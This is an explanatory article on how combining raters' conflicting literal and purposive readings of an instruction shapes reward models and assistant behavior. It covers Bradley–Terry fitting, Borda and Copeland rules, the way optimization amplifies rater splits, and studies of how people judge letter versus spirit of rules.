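# How combining raters' conflicting readings of an instruction shapes reward models and AI behavior

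## Background: two readings of an instruction, and how ratings train a model

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. Raters read a model's responses and mark which ones are better, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is simplest when raters agree, but they often disagree, including about what an instruction means. Some judge a response by the instruction's exact words, others by the purpose behind them. To train the model, the company has to combine these conflicting ratings, and how it does so affects whether the assistant follows one reading, tries to serve both, or does something in between.

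An operator is a business or developer that deploys an AI model and gives it standing instructions. Suppose an operator that sells home electronics gives the assistant on its support page the instruction "Keep every reply under 50 words." A customer asks how to reset a device. The procedure has nine steps, and explaining them takes about 300 words.

On the literal reading, the instruction requires exactly what it states, so a 300-word reply breaks it. On the purposive reading, it requires whatever serves its author's evident aim. The operator presumably wanted to spare customers long-winded replies, and giving them half a reset procedure doesn't serve that aim. Both readings are defensible. The operator may have meant the limit strictly because the chat window cuts off anything longer than a few lines, or may have been thinking of questions about opening hours and never pictured a nine-step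 answer. The assistant can't tell which from the instruction alone.

The assistant could reply in at least four ways:

| Reply | Length | What the customer gets | The 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | under 50 words | a fragment of the procedure, with steps missing | kept |
| Purposive | about 300 words | all nine steps | broken |
| Hedged | under 50 words | a short summary and an offer of the full steps | kept for now |
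| Midpoint | about 200 words | roughly six of the nine steps | broken |

The literal and purposive replies are both committed responses, meaning that each follows one reading and does not mention the other. A hedged response serves both readings in part, or names both. Here the hedge partly postpones the problem. If the customer accepts the offer, the assistant must either send 300 words or give the steps one message at a time, which would fit the limit at about 33 words each. A midpoint response lies between the two readings and satisfies neither, because it is four times too long for anyone who cares about the limit and leaves anyone who cares about the device stuck at step six.

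Raters split when some apply the literal reading of an instruction and others the purposive one. They may split because some of them made a mistake, because they imagine different people writing the instruction, or because they disagree about how strictly to follow its wording. The cause affects who should decide which reading to use.

### What the developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. Both companies reject purely literal readings of instructions, but neither gives a rule that settles the 50-word case.

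In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, and someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic explained that it generally prefers principles with reasons attached because specific rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw or when a model follows them too rigidly.

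When an operator did not foresee a situation, Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider what the operator would most plausibly want. Their example resembles the 50-word case. An operator tells Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers don't write in English, or may have wanted English whatever language the customer uses. If the context doesn't help, they suggest that Claude might answer formally in both languages. Hedging is fairly easy here because one reply can include both languages, whereas in the 50-word case no reply can be both under 50 words and 300 words long.

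Other passages support different replies. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to follow restrictive operator instructions whenever there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, as when an airline forbids its assistant to discuss the weather. That favors the literal reply. But they also object to Claude giving a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why, which counts against the midpoint reply and any literal reply that silently drops steps. They recommend asking in cases of genuine ambiguity, but they also want Claude to assume the operator is not present in the conversation unless the context indicates otherwise, so Claude can ask only the customer, who didn't write the rule.

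In the section "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions" of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks the assistant to consider the underlying intent and the context as well as the literal wording. If the user's intent stays unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess", stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. It must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. The purposive reading is sometimes stricter than the literal one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant that it is an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer's wording doesn't prohibit sports, but OpenAI wants the assistant to steer back to cooking because the request violates the spirit of the instruction.

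OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. They cover teenage users, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, among other things, but none of the listed changes concerns letter and spirit. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI still told the model to prioritize "the letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions when instructions conflict.

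A rater who had studied both documents could defend either committed reply to the customer and make a decent case for the hedge. So the ratings depend a good deal on the raters' own judgments.

### From ratings to a trained assistant

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard pipeline for training a model on ratings, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The pipeline begins with a model that can already hold a conversation. Raters see a prompt (in the running example, the operator's instruction plus the customer's question) and two or more candidate responses, which they either compare or score individually.

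Two public datasets show the two formats. In MultiPref, described in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), four raters compared each pair of responses and either chose the better one, noting whether their preference was slight or significant, or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5.

Training an assistant takes far more judgments than people can supply, so the developer uses the ratings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. The developer fits it to predict the raters' verdicts, then uses it to score responses that no human has rated. Halpern and colleagues point out that it has to generalize to new responses, to new prompts, and from a small group of raters to the whole population of users. What it learns from raters'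 disagreement over a 50-word limit may therefore also affect its scores for "use at most three bullet points".

The standard formula for turning pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. In words, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. In symbols:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives to A and B. If the scores are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by 1 point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

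The developer fits the model by adjusting it to make the raters' verdicts as probable as possible under the formula. In practice this means minimizing the sum of log(1 + e^(−d)) over all the comparisons, where d is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A comparison adds little to the sum if the reward model scored the chosen response well above the rejected one, and a lot if it scored the chosen response well below.

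Halpern and colleagues stress that this procedure assumes raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a truth they all share. That seems reasonable for a question with a right answer, which a tired rater occasionally gets wrong. But it mistakes the cause of disagreement when raters read the instruction differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the purposive reply because they read for purpose, and 40% prefer the literal reply because they read for words. The formula fits these verdicts exactly as it would if all the raters had applied the same standard and found the two replies hard to separate.

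In the last stage, the developer trains the assistant itself. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The developer maximizes the average score minus a penalty, which is 1/β times a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A larger β pushes the assistant harder toward high scores. In the idealized solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score). Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues treat DPO, too, as a method that contains an aggregation rule.

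### Where conflicting ratings merge

Suppose five raters compare the purposive reply with the literal one, and three prefer the purposive reply. The developer can reduce their disagreement to a single verdict when it makes the labels, when it fits the reward model, or when it optimizes the assistant.

At the labeling stage, the developer may keep only the majority label, so the 3–2 split becomes the same training example as a unanimous 5–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues describe this as standard practice, and Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent deployments do it deliberately, discarding the minority votes as noise. If raters give numerical scores, the developer may average them instead. If three raters give the purposive reply a 5 and two give it a 1, its average is 3.4, about the same as for a dull reply that all five raters found passable.

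The developer can also leave the conflict unresolved at this stage by using pooled labels, which keep each rater's verdict as a separate training example but drop the rater's identity. The reward model then trains on three examples that favor the purposive reply and two that favor the literal one.

Pooling the ratings delays the merging until the reward model is fitted, because an ordinary reward model still gives each response only one score. With just two replies, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the one at which the predicted share of wins equals the observed share. For a 60–40 split, that gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The gap reflects the size of the split, but it doesn't show whether raters read the instruction differently or found the choice close. If the majority label, "purposive wins", replaces the individual ratings, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens,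 so no finite gap is best. Only the other training data and the end of training limit the gap.

Numerical scores are simpler. A reward model trained to minimize squared error moves toward the mean, so in the ideal case, training on five conflicting scores separately gives the same 3.4 as averaging them first. When there are more than two replies to compare, an ideal Bradley–Terry fit on pooled labels ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule based on each option's average share of wins against the others.

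Optimizing the assistant can still turn a narrow lead into near-certainty. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small gap in scores can shift a lot of probability when β is large. In the running example, if the starting model is equally likely to write the purposive and the literal reply, a gap of 0.41 makes the odds after training 1.5 to the power β in favor of the purposive. With β at 1, the assistant gives the purposive reply 60% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred it. This rises to 88% with β at 5 and 98% with β at 10. At 98%, the two dissenting raters have almost no influence on what customers see, even though the developer kept their votes and the reward model fitted them correctly.

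The starting model also affects the result. If it wrote the literal reply nine times out of ten before training, then with β at 5 the literal reply would remain more common, at about 54%, despite its lower score. These calculations cover only two replies, but the hedged and midpoint replies are also candidates. Once raters compare all four, their second and third choices also matter.

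## Mathematical results: which response each way of combining ratings favors

In the example of the customer with the nine-step reset, leaving aside the midpoint reply for now, raters compare the purposive reply, the literal reply and the hedge, which gives a short summary and offers the full steps. Suppose 60% of the raters apply the purposive reading and rank the purposive reply first, the hedge second and the literal reply last. The other 40% apply the literal reading and rank the replies in the reverse order. All the raters are careful, so they disagree only because they read the instruction differently.

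Pooling the labels ranks each reply by its average share of wins against the other two, which is its Borda count. The purposive reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, and the literal reply wins 40%. The hedge wins 60% against the literal reply but only 40% against the purposive one, so it averages 50%. The purposive reply therefore ranks first. It also wins under majority labels, because 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others.

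Averaging the ratings gives a different winner. Suppose each rater gives 5 to the reply that follows their own reading, 1 to the reply that follows the other reading, and 4 to the hedge.

| Reply | Borda count (pooled labels) | Contests won (majority labels) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposive | 0.60 | 2 of 2 | 3.4 |
| Hedged | 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 4.0 |
| Literal | 0.40 | 0 of 2 | 2.6 |

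The hedge wins on average ratings whenever its mean exceeds 3.4. If raters found the offer of more steps irritating and gave the hedge a 3, the purposive reply would win here too. The purposive reply averages 1 + 4p, where p is the share of purposive raters, so a larger majority raises the mean the hedge needs to win. At 75%, the purposive reply ties with a hedge rated 4.

None of this affects the votes, because the hedge's rating could be 1.5 or 4.9 without changing how anyone ranks the replies, so every comparison would stay the same. The hedge can win on votes only if more raters rank it first. If 10 of every 100 raters switched from "purposive, then hedge" to "hedge, then purposive", the two replies would tie under both pooled and majority labels, and an eleventh switch would put the hedge ahead.

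### Why pooled labels follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the link between Bradley–Terry fitting and the Borda count for reward models trained on data with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the raters' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. A rater's identity is one example. They also mention raters who interpret the labeling instructions differently, which is very close to the splits discussed here.

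The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any score can reduce the training loss. Working out that condition for one response gives an equation between its actual and its predicted share of wins:

Borda count of A = average over opponents B of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side rises as A's score rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and the two rankings agree. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

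In the running example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for the purposive reply, 0 for the hedge and −0.27 for the literal reply. From these, the reward model predicts that the purposive reply beats the hedge 57% of the time and beats the literal reply 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so the predictions are right only on average. The formula can't match both figures because it requires the score gap between the first and last replies to equal the sum of the two smaller gaps.

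Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, a reward model that can give each response any score, and raters who see every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the result without the last assumption. If some responses come up more often than others, the ranking follows a weighted Borda count, in which a win against a frequently shown response counts for more than a win against a rarely shown one.

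Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' individual rankings, which gives a more intuitive way to get the same counts. With three replies, a rater's favorite gets 1, the middle one 0.5 and the last 0. The middle reply gets 0.5 no matter how far it falls short of the rater's favorite. The purposive reply ranks first for 60% of raters and last for the rest, so its count is 0.6. The hedge ranks in the middle for everyone, so its count is 0.5.

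Halpern and colleagues identify the corresponding rule for majority labels as the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by the number of other responses it beats in a majority vote.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Averaging the ratings favored the hedge because a rating partly shows how much a person likes a reply. Training on numerical scores yields each response's mean score, so it also recovers the response's average utility (its average value to all raters), provided one rater's 4 means roughly the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

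Raters' choices between two replies may not show which reply has the higher average value. Suppose the literal reply is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the purposive reply is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is +1 and the assistant should give it. In another population, it is worth +1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1 and the assistant should not give it. Raters split 50–50 in both populations, so the developer gets identical data from them, and whichever ranking the training method produces is wrong for one of the populations.

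Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a related result for raters who don't always pick their favorite but choose noisily, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. With one such rater, the fitted scores converge on the rater's true scores as the number of comparisons grows, but with two who disagree, every training method can produce scores arbitrarily far from the average of their true scores.

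Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons do rank responses by average utility when disagreement behaves like independent noise with the same spread for every response. Disagreement over how to read an instruction meets neither condition. A rater who likes the literal reply more than average will like the purposive one less than average, so the deviations aren't independent. The spread also varies, since raters in the example disagree by 4 points about each committed reply and not at all about the hedge.

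Pooled labels can even pick a response that loses on both of the other methods. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses:

- Response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, for an average of 6.
- Response B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, for an average of 2.8.
- Response C is worth 2 to everyone.

A has the highest average and beats both B and C by 60–40. But B beats C by 90–10, so its average share of wins is 0.65, against 0.60 for A. Bradley–Terry fitting therefore ranks B first. Almost everyone finds B slightly better than C, and the Borda count gives that more weight than the large benefit most people get from A.

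The potential loss grows as people choose more decisively. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, so a distortion of 2 means that people get half the benefit they could have had. Halpern and colleagues summarize the bounds for utilities between 0 and 1. They measure decisiveness with a parameter η, and at high η even a slight preference produces a nearly certain choice. If the developer optimizes without penalizing departures from the starting model, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains the assistant on pairwise votes without first turning them into scores,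 reaches that limit.

Decisive raters make things worse because their choices reveal less about how much they care. A rater who picks A only 55% of the time evidently doesn't care much, whereas a perfectly decisive rater gives the same answer whether the difference is trivial or enormous.

Developers can solve part of this problem by collecting more comparisons from each rater. With only one comparison per rater, they cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify which types of rater exist and how common each is.

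### How the pool of candidates changes the winner

The Borda count averages over opponents, so it depends on which opponents are in the pool. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues give a small example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Two people rank three colors red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Most of the five prefer blue to red, yet red wins the Borda count with seven pairwise wins to blue's six, because everyone prefers red to green and only three people prefer blue to green. If green is removed from the pool, blue wins.

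The same thing can hand victory to the minority's reading. Add two inferior copies of the literal reply to the pool, say one with a typo and one that leaves out another step. Everyone ranks the copies just below the original, in the same order. The pool now has five replies:

| Reply | Borda count (pooled labels) | Contests won (majority labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.70 | 2 of 4 |
| Purposive | 0.60 | 4 of 4 |
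| Hedged | 0.55 | 3 of 4 |
| Literal, first copy | 0.45 | 1 of 4 |
| Literal, second copy | 0.20 | 0 of 4 |

The literal reply still loses to the purposive reply and to the hedge by 60–40. But it now wins two more contests by 100–0, so its average share of wins rises from 0.40 to 0.70, even though no rater has changed their mind. Its percentile among purposive raters rises from the very bottom to the middle because its own copies rank below it. Under majority labels the purposive reply still wins, since it beats all four rivals.

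The literal reply overtakes the purposive reply only if the copies are clearly worse than the original, with more than 80% of raters preferring the original to each copy. If raters couldn't tell the copies from the original and split evenly, the literal reply would reach only 0.45. A single copy that everyone dislikes produces a tie at 0.60.

A developer could easily build such a pool by accident. The candidates usually come from the model itself, and a model that tends to write short replies will produce many of them, some botched. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that a language model can express one answer in many slightly different forms, so the number of versions in the pool partly reflects how the developer sampled and filtered them.

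Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write the descriptions and play three types of rater, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. On the original data, the fitted reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After they added near-duplicates of some descriptions, those about art scored highest on average. They used simulated raters and designed the pool of descriptions to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how often near-duplicates matter in practice.

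They also propose a fix that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates split one region's weight. With these weights, the scores in the Paris test barely changed, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method stays stable when someone adds a near-duplicate. The developer still has to decide what counts as close. A program that measures similarity of wording may rate two short replies to the customer as almost identical, even if one omits the step that makes the reset work.

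### When there are more than two readings

With two opposed readings, a hedge that every rater ranks second cannot win on votes. Its Borda count is 0.5 however the raters divide, and the larger group's reply always scores higher. This result fits poorly with the Borda count's reputation for favoring compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) also associates it with consensus options.

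The reputation makes more sense with a third reading. Suppose some raters take the 50-word limit as a sign that the chat is only for quick questions, so the assistant should pass anything longer to a human agent. The hedge is then a short summary with an offer of either the full steps or an agent. If the three readings are equally common and every rater ranks the hedge second, two-thirds of raters prefer it to each committed reply. The hedge now wins under both majority and pooled labels, with a Borda count of 0.67 against an average of 0.44 for the committed replies.

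More generally, a hedge that everyone ranks second beats every committed reply in a majority vote as long as no reading has the support of half the raters. Pooled labels can favor the hedge even when one reading has majority support. Suppose 55% of raters apply the purposive reading, 25% the literal reading and 20% the "call an agent" reading, and both minorities rank the purposive reply last. The purposive reply beats every rival 55–45, so majority labels produce an assistant that commits to it. But its Borda count is only 0.55. The hedge loses to the purposive reply 45–55 and beats the other two 75–25 and 80–20, which gives it a Borda count of 0.67, so pooled labels produce an assistant that hedges.

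### When a midpoint wins

Suppose raters care only about length. The 60% who read the instruction for its purpose want 300 words, and the 40% who read it literally want 50. Each rater's score falls as a reply gets further from their ideal length. Whether the 200-word compromise or another reply scores highest overall depends on how the score falls with distance.

One possibility is that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. To match the earlier ratings, let a rater give a 5 at their own ideal and a 1 at the other group's:

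rating = 5 − 4 × ((length − ideal) / 250)²

The average rating then peaks at the average of the ideals, 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 50 = 200 words. Purposive raters give that reply 4.36 and literal raters give it 3.56, for a mean of 4.04. A 300-word reply gets 3.4. The midpoint even edges out the hedge, at 4.0. (The square here describes the raters' dissatisfaction, not the squared error that a developer may use to fit a reward model.)

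If a rater's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from their preferred length, the 300-word reply gets a higher average rating than the 200-word reply. Between 50 and 300 words, each extra word raises the rating from each of the 60% who prefer the longer reply by as much as it lowers the rating from each of the other 40%, so the average keeps rising up to 300 words. The 200-word reply averages only 3.08.

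If raters always vote for the reply closer to their ideal, 300 words also wins the pairwise votes on either assumption, because 60% of them prefer the longer of any two replies between 50 and 300 words. The purposive reply therefore wins under both pooled and majority labels.

Averaging produces a midpoint when raters forgive small departures from their ideal and object strongly to large ones. Raters seem likely to judge formality or the amount of background detail this way, since somewhat more or less than they would like is fine. They seem less likely to judge the reset this way. A 200-word reply that stops at step six is nearly useless to a purposive rater and already far too long for a literal one. If both groups gave it a 2, it would finish behind even the literal reply. Averaging is more likely to favor the hedge for the reset.

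Votes can still lead to a midpoint if people choose noisily and the assistant samples from a range of responses. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two coffee drinkers. On a temperature scale from −10 to 10, one liked iced coffee at around −2.5 and the other liked hot coffee at around 2.5. The program repeatedly drew two temperatures at random, let the iced-coffee drinker choose 40% of the time and the hot-coffee drinker 60%, and did not record who chose. The choices were noisy, but more reliable when the preference was stronger. A model trained as if one person had made all the choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them liked.

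The Borda theorem helps explain this. Between the two ideals, warming a cup slightly pleases one drinker and annoys the other, so its share of wins changes slowly. Temperatures far outside that range lose with both drinkers. Temperatures between the ideals therefore get fairly similar scores, and because this model served each temperature in proportion to e^score, many cups landed in the middle. Applied to the published settings, the theorem also puts the best-scoring temperature at about 1.3 instead of 2.5, because near the hot-coffee drinker's ideal, that drinker hardly distinguishes between cups while the iced-coffee drinker still clearly prefers the cooler one.

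Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern with sentence length, which is closer to the 50-word case. They trained one language model on short sentences (up to 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and another on long ones (30 to 50 tokens), and used each as a simulated rater. A third model, trained on an even mixture of the two raters' choices, produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of the first two. When they replaced the pair with a single simulated rater that favored both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the trained model wrote short sentences and long ones.

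One person with two favorites therefore generates different data from two people with one favorite each, but standard training treats all the data as coming from one person. In the coffee simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two drinkers' tastes without knowing who made which choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

### How optimization magnifies a split

How often customers see the top-scoring reply depends on the last stage, when the developer trains the assistant on the scores. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive a formula for two competing responses. If a share p of raters prefers a response, its probability after ideal training is proportional to

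starting probability × p^(1/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a small β means strong optimization. In the previous section, β was 1 divided by this weight, so a large β meant strong optimization. The earlier 60/40 calculation is a special case of the formula.

Slocum and colleagues put the values that developers typically use between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula then raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. From an even start, the assistant's replies divide as follows:

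| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51/49 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 98/2 | practically 100/0 |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 99.9999/0.0001 | practically 100/0 |

With β at 0.01, if just two raters in a hundred changed sides, an assistant that gives the purposive reply 98% of the time would instead give the literal reply 98% of the time. A developer who saw only the finished assistant could not tell whether a bare majority of raters or nearly all of them had favored the reply it usually gives.

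The starting model matters more when raters are closely split. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split multiplies the odds of the purposive reply by about 58, enough to overcome all but a very strong initial lean toward the literal reply. A 51/49 split multiplies them by only 1.5, so even a 60/40 initial lean toward the literal reply would roughly cancel the raters' preference.

When all three replies are available, the pooled scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27 give the purposive reply about 93% of the probability at β = 0.1, the hedge about 6% and the literal reply less than 1%. If the developer instead uses the averaged ratings directly as scores, the hedge leads the purposive reply by 0.6 points, and the assistant hedges more than 99% of the time. Strong optimization favors whichever reply scores highest, so it produces commitment only if that reply is a committed one.

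With no penalty, the assistant always gives the top-scoring response. Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) that this makes standard training equivalent to choosing the Borda winner. That winner needn't be the majority's choice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) includes an example in which one response beats every other by majority vote, but a fully optimized model always gives a different response with a better average rank.

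Amplifying the majority preference can help when raters disagree because of random error, since it reduces noise as taking a vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. But the formula depends only on p, so it amplifies disagreement over how to read the instruction just as much.

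Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the penalty, which uses a single setting to keep the assistant close to the starting model and to keep its responses varied. Using separate weights for closeness and variety changes the exponent on p from 1/β to 1/α, where α is the weight on variety. If α is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the assistant's responses. Each customer would still get one reading or the other, more or less at random.

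### Which assumptions real training breaks

These results describe ideal cases. The raters in the running example have fixed rankings and never make mistakes, whereas real raters are inconsistent, and a few careless ones can decide a 51/49 split. The amplification formula describes the best possible assistant for a given set of scores. Actual training may stop well short of the percentages in the table, which show the direction and strength of the optimization pressure.

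The Borda theorem also needs many votes on each pair of responses. Procaccia and colleagues observe that when a model writes fresh responses for every comparison, each response typically appears in only one comparison. For data of roughly this kind, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that standard training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one vote per pair, there is no minority vote to keep or discard, so pooled labels and majority labels are the same. But that one label may differ from the one most raters would give. In the running example, it would come from a literal rater 40% of the time.

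In practice, a reward model makes up for sparse votes by generalizing. It learns from thousands of prompts with length limits, and conflicting labels on similar prompts push the same parameters in different directions. The model therefore pools raters' judgments across prompts, even if no two raters ever judge the same pair. How closely the outcome follows a Borda count depends on which prompts the model treats as similar, which the theorem doesn't cover.

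The theorem allows each response whatever score fits best, but a real reward model generalizes by computing all its scores from shared parameters, so adjusting one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied a simple version whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. No such model can reproduce the Borda count in general, and the fitted model can even violate unanimity. Every rater, literal or purposive, could prefer a correct summary of the reset to one with a wrong step, and the model could still give the wrong one the higher score. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended this failure to richer kinds of reward model.

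## Studies of raters: how often people split over a reading

The 60/40 split in the running example is invented, but two lines of research give some idea of real splits. Experimental philosophers have asked people whether someone broke a rule when its wording and purpose point to different answers. AI researchers have examined disagreements in the ratings that developers use to train reward models.

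### Rules whose wording and purpose conflict

The experiments grew out of a dispute between two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller, who argued in 1958 about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the wording settled clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller asked about a working army truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle too, but it endangers nobody, and Fuller expected readers to see at once that the ban doesn't cover it.

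To find out how people actually judge such cases, experimenters vary the wording and the purpose independently. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe a typical scenario. A rule forbids shoes in an apartment, and its aim is to keep the floor clean. Participants then judge four visitors:

| Visitor | Literal reading | Purposive reading |
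|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | broke the rule | broke the rule |
| Brand-new shoes | broke the rule | did not |
| Bare, muddy feet | did not | broke the rule |
| Bare, clean feet | did not | did not |

The readings conflict only over the new shoes and the muddy feet. The new shoes break only the instruction's wording, like the 300-word reply to the customer. The muddy feet defeat only its purpose, as would an answer to the sports question in OpenAI's recipe-app example.

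In one experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases like these under four rules, about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. About 62% saw a violation when someone broke only the wording, as with the new shoes, and about 22% did when someone defeated only the purpose, as with the muddy feet. The majority therefore followed the literal reading in both kinds of case. Volunteers with legal training showed the same pattern.

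The 62/38 figure is the relevant one for the 50-word limit. It is close to the split in the running example, but with the sides reversed. If raters split this way and the model started out equally likely to give either reply, then by the amplification formula from the previous section, with β at 0.1, the trained assistant would give the literal reply about 99% of the time.

Averages over several rules hide a lot of variation between cases. Another 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking at customers. While 97% said that a misbehaved dog broke the rule and 7% said that a goldfish did, they split almost evenly over a guide dog, with 48% seeing a violation. If five raters drawn at random from a population split 48/52 decided a label by majority vote, they would side with the minority 46% of the time, so similar prompts would get opposite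 labels.

### What pushes people toward the wording

Hannikainen and an international team ran similar experiments in 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across all the studies (*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, 2022). People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, but the size of this difference varied markedly between countries. The team traced the variation to moral judgment. In some countries, whether people thought an act was wrong had more influence on whether they thought it broke the rule than in others.

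Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios. A law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath shows a trace of alcohol. One driver has used mouthwash that contains alcohol, which violates only the text of the law. Another has taken ecstasy, which defeats the law's purpose but doesn't register on the breathalyzer.

Legal experts leaned further toward the text than laypeople did, because they were more inclined to set aside their moral view of the act. People also stuck more closely to the literal meaning in a two-player game where Hannikainen's team rewarded them for coordinating their verdicts but did not let them communicate. Even people who disagree about a rule's purpose can see its words, so the easiest verdict for each player to expect from the other is the one that follows the wording.

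Raters may face a similar incentive. A developer that checks raters against one another and drops those who often dissent gives them a reason to guess the common answer. The game suggests they would guess the literal reading. If so, some of the agreement in the data would come from the screening, and the developer would have favored the literal reading without deciding to.

The time people have to answer also matters. Nunes and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues (2023) in which some participants had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds first. Breaking a rule's wording raised the chance of a "violation" verdict by 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group, while defeating its purpose raised it by 39 and 24 points respectively. Hurried people therefore condemned text-only violations just 9 points more often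 than purpose-only ones, compared with about 42 points after a delay. The delayed group also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, which may account for part of the difference.

The other questions on a form can change how people rate rule violations. In one experiment, 364 people rated their agreement that a person had broken a rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some answered only that question or also judged whether the person's act matched the rule's wording. They rated text-only and purpose-only violations almost the same, with averages of 3.46 and 3.54. Others were also asked whether the person was morally blameworthy, and their averages were 4.58 for text-only violations and 3.45 for purpose-only ones. People who can express blame separately probably interpret the question about the rule as being about whether the person complied with its wording.

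Rating forms could easily have the same effect. Suppose a form asks whether a response followed the operator's instruction and then asks whether it helped the customer. Raters might answer the first question more literally than if it were the only one. The developer would then be choosing between readings of the instruction when choosing which question's answers to train on.

### How language models compare

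Developers often use language models in place of human raters, or alongside them. Nunes and colleagues tested 13 models in five experiments on rule violations. In one experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judged either scenarios from earlier research or new ones written after the models' training data ended. For example, a blind man's guide dog became a disabled customer's service dog. The rule's text and its purpose both affected every model's verdicts. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new scenarios, which the researchers had not expected. All four models shifted in the same direction, and they could not have memorized that shift from published results.

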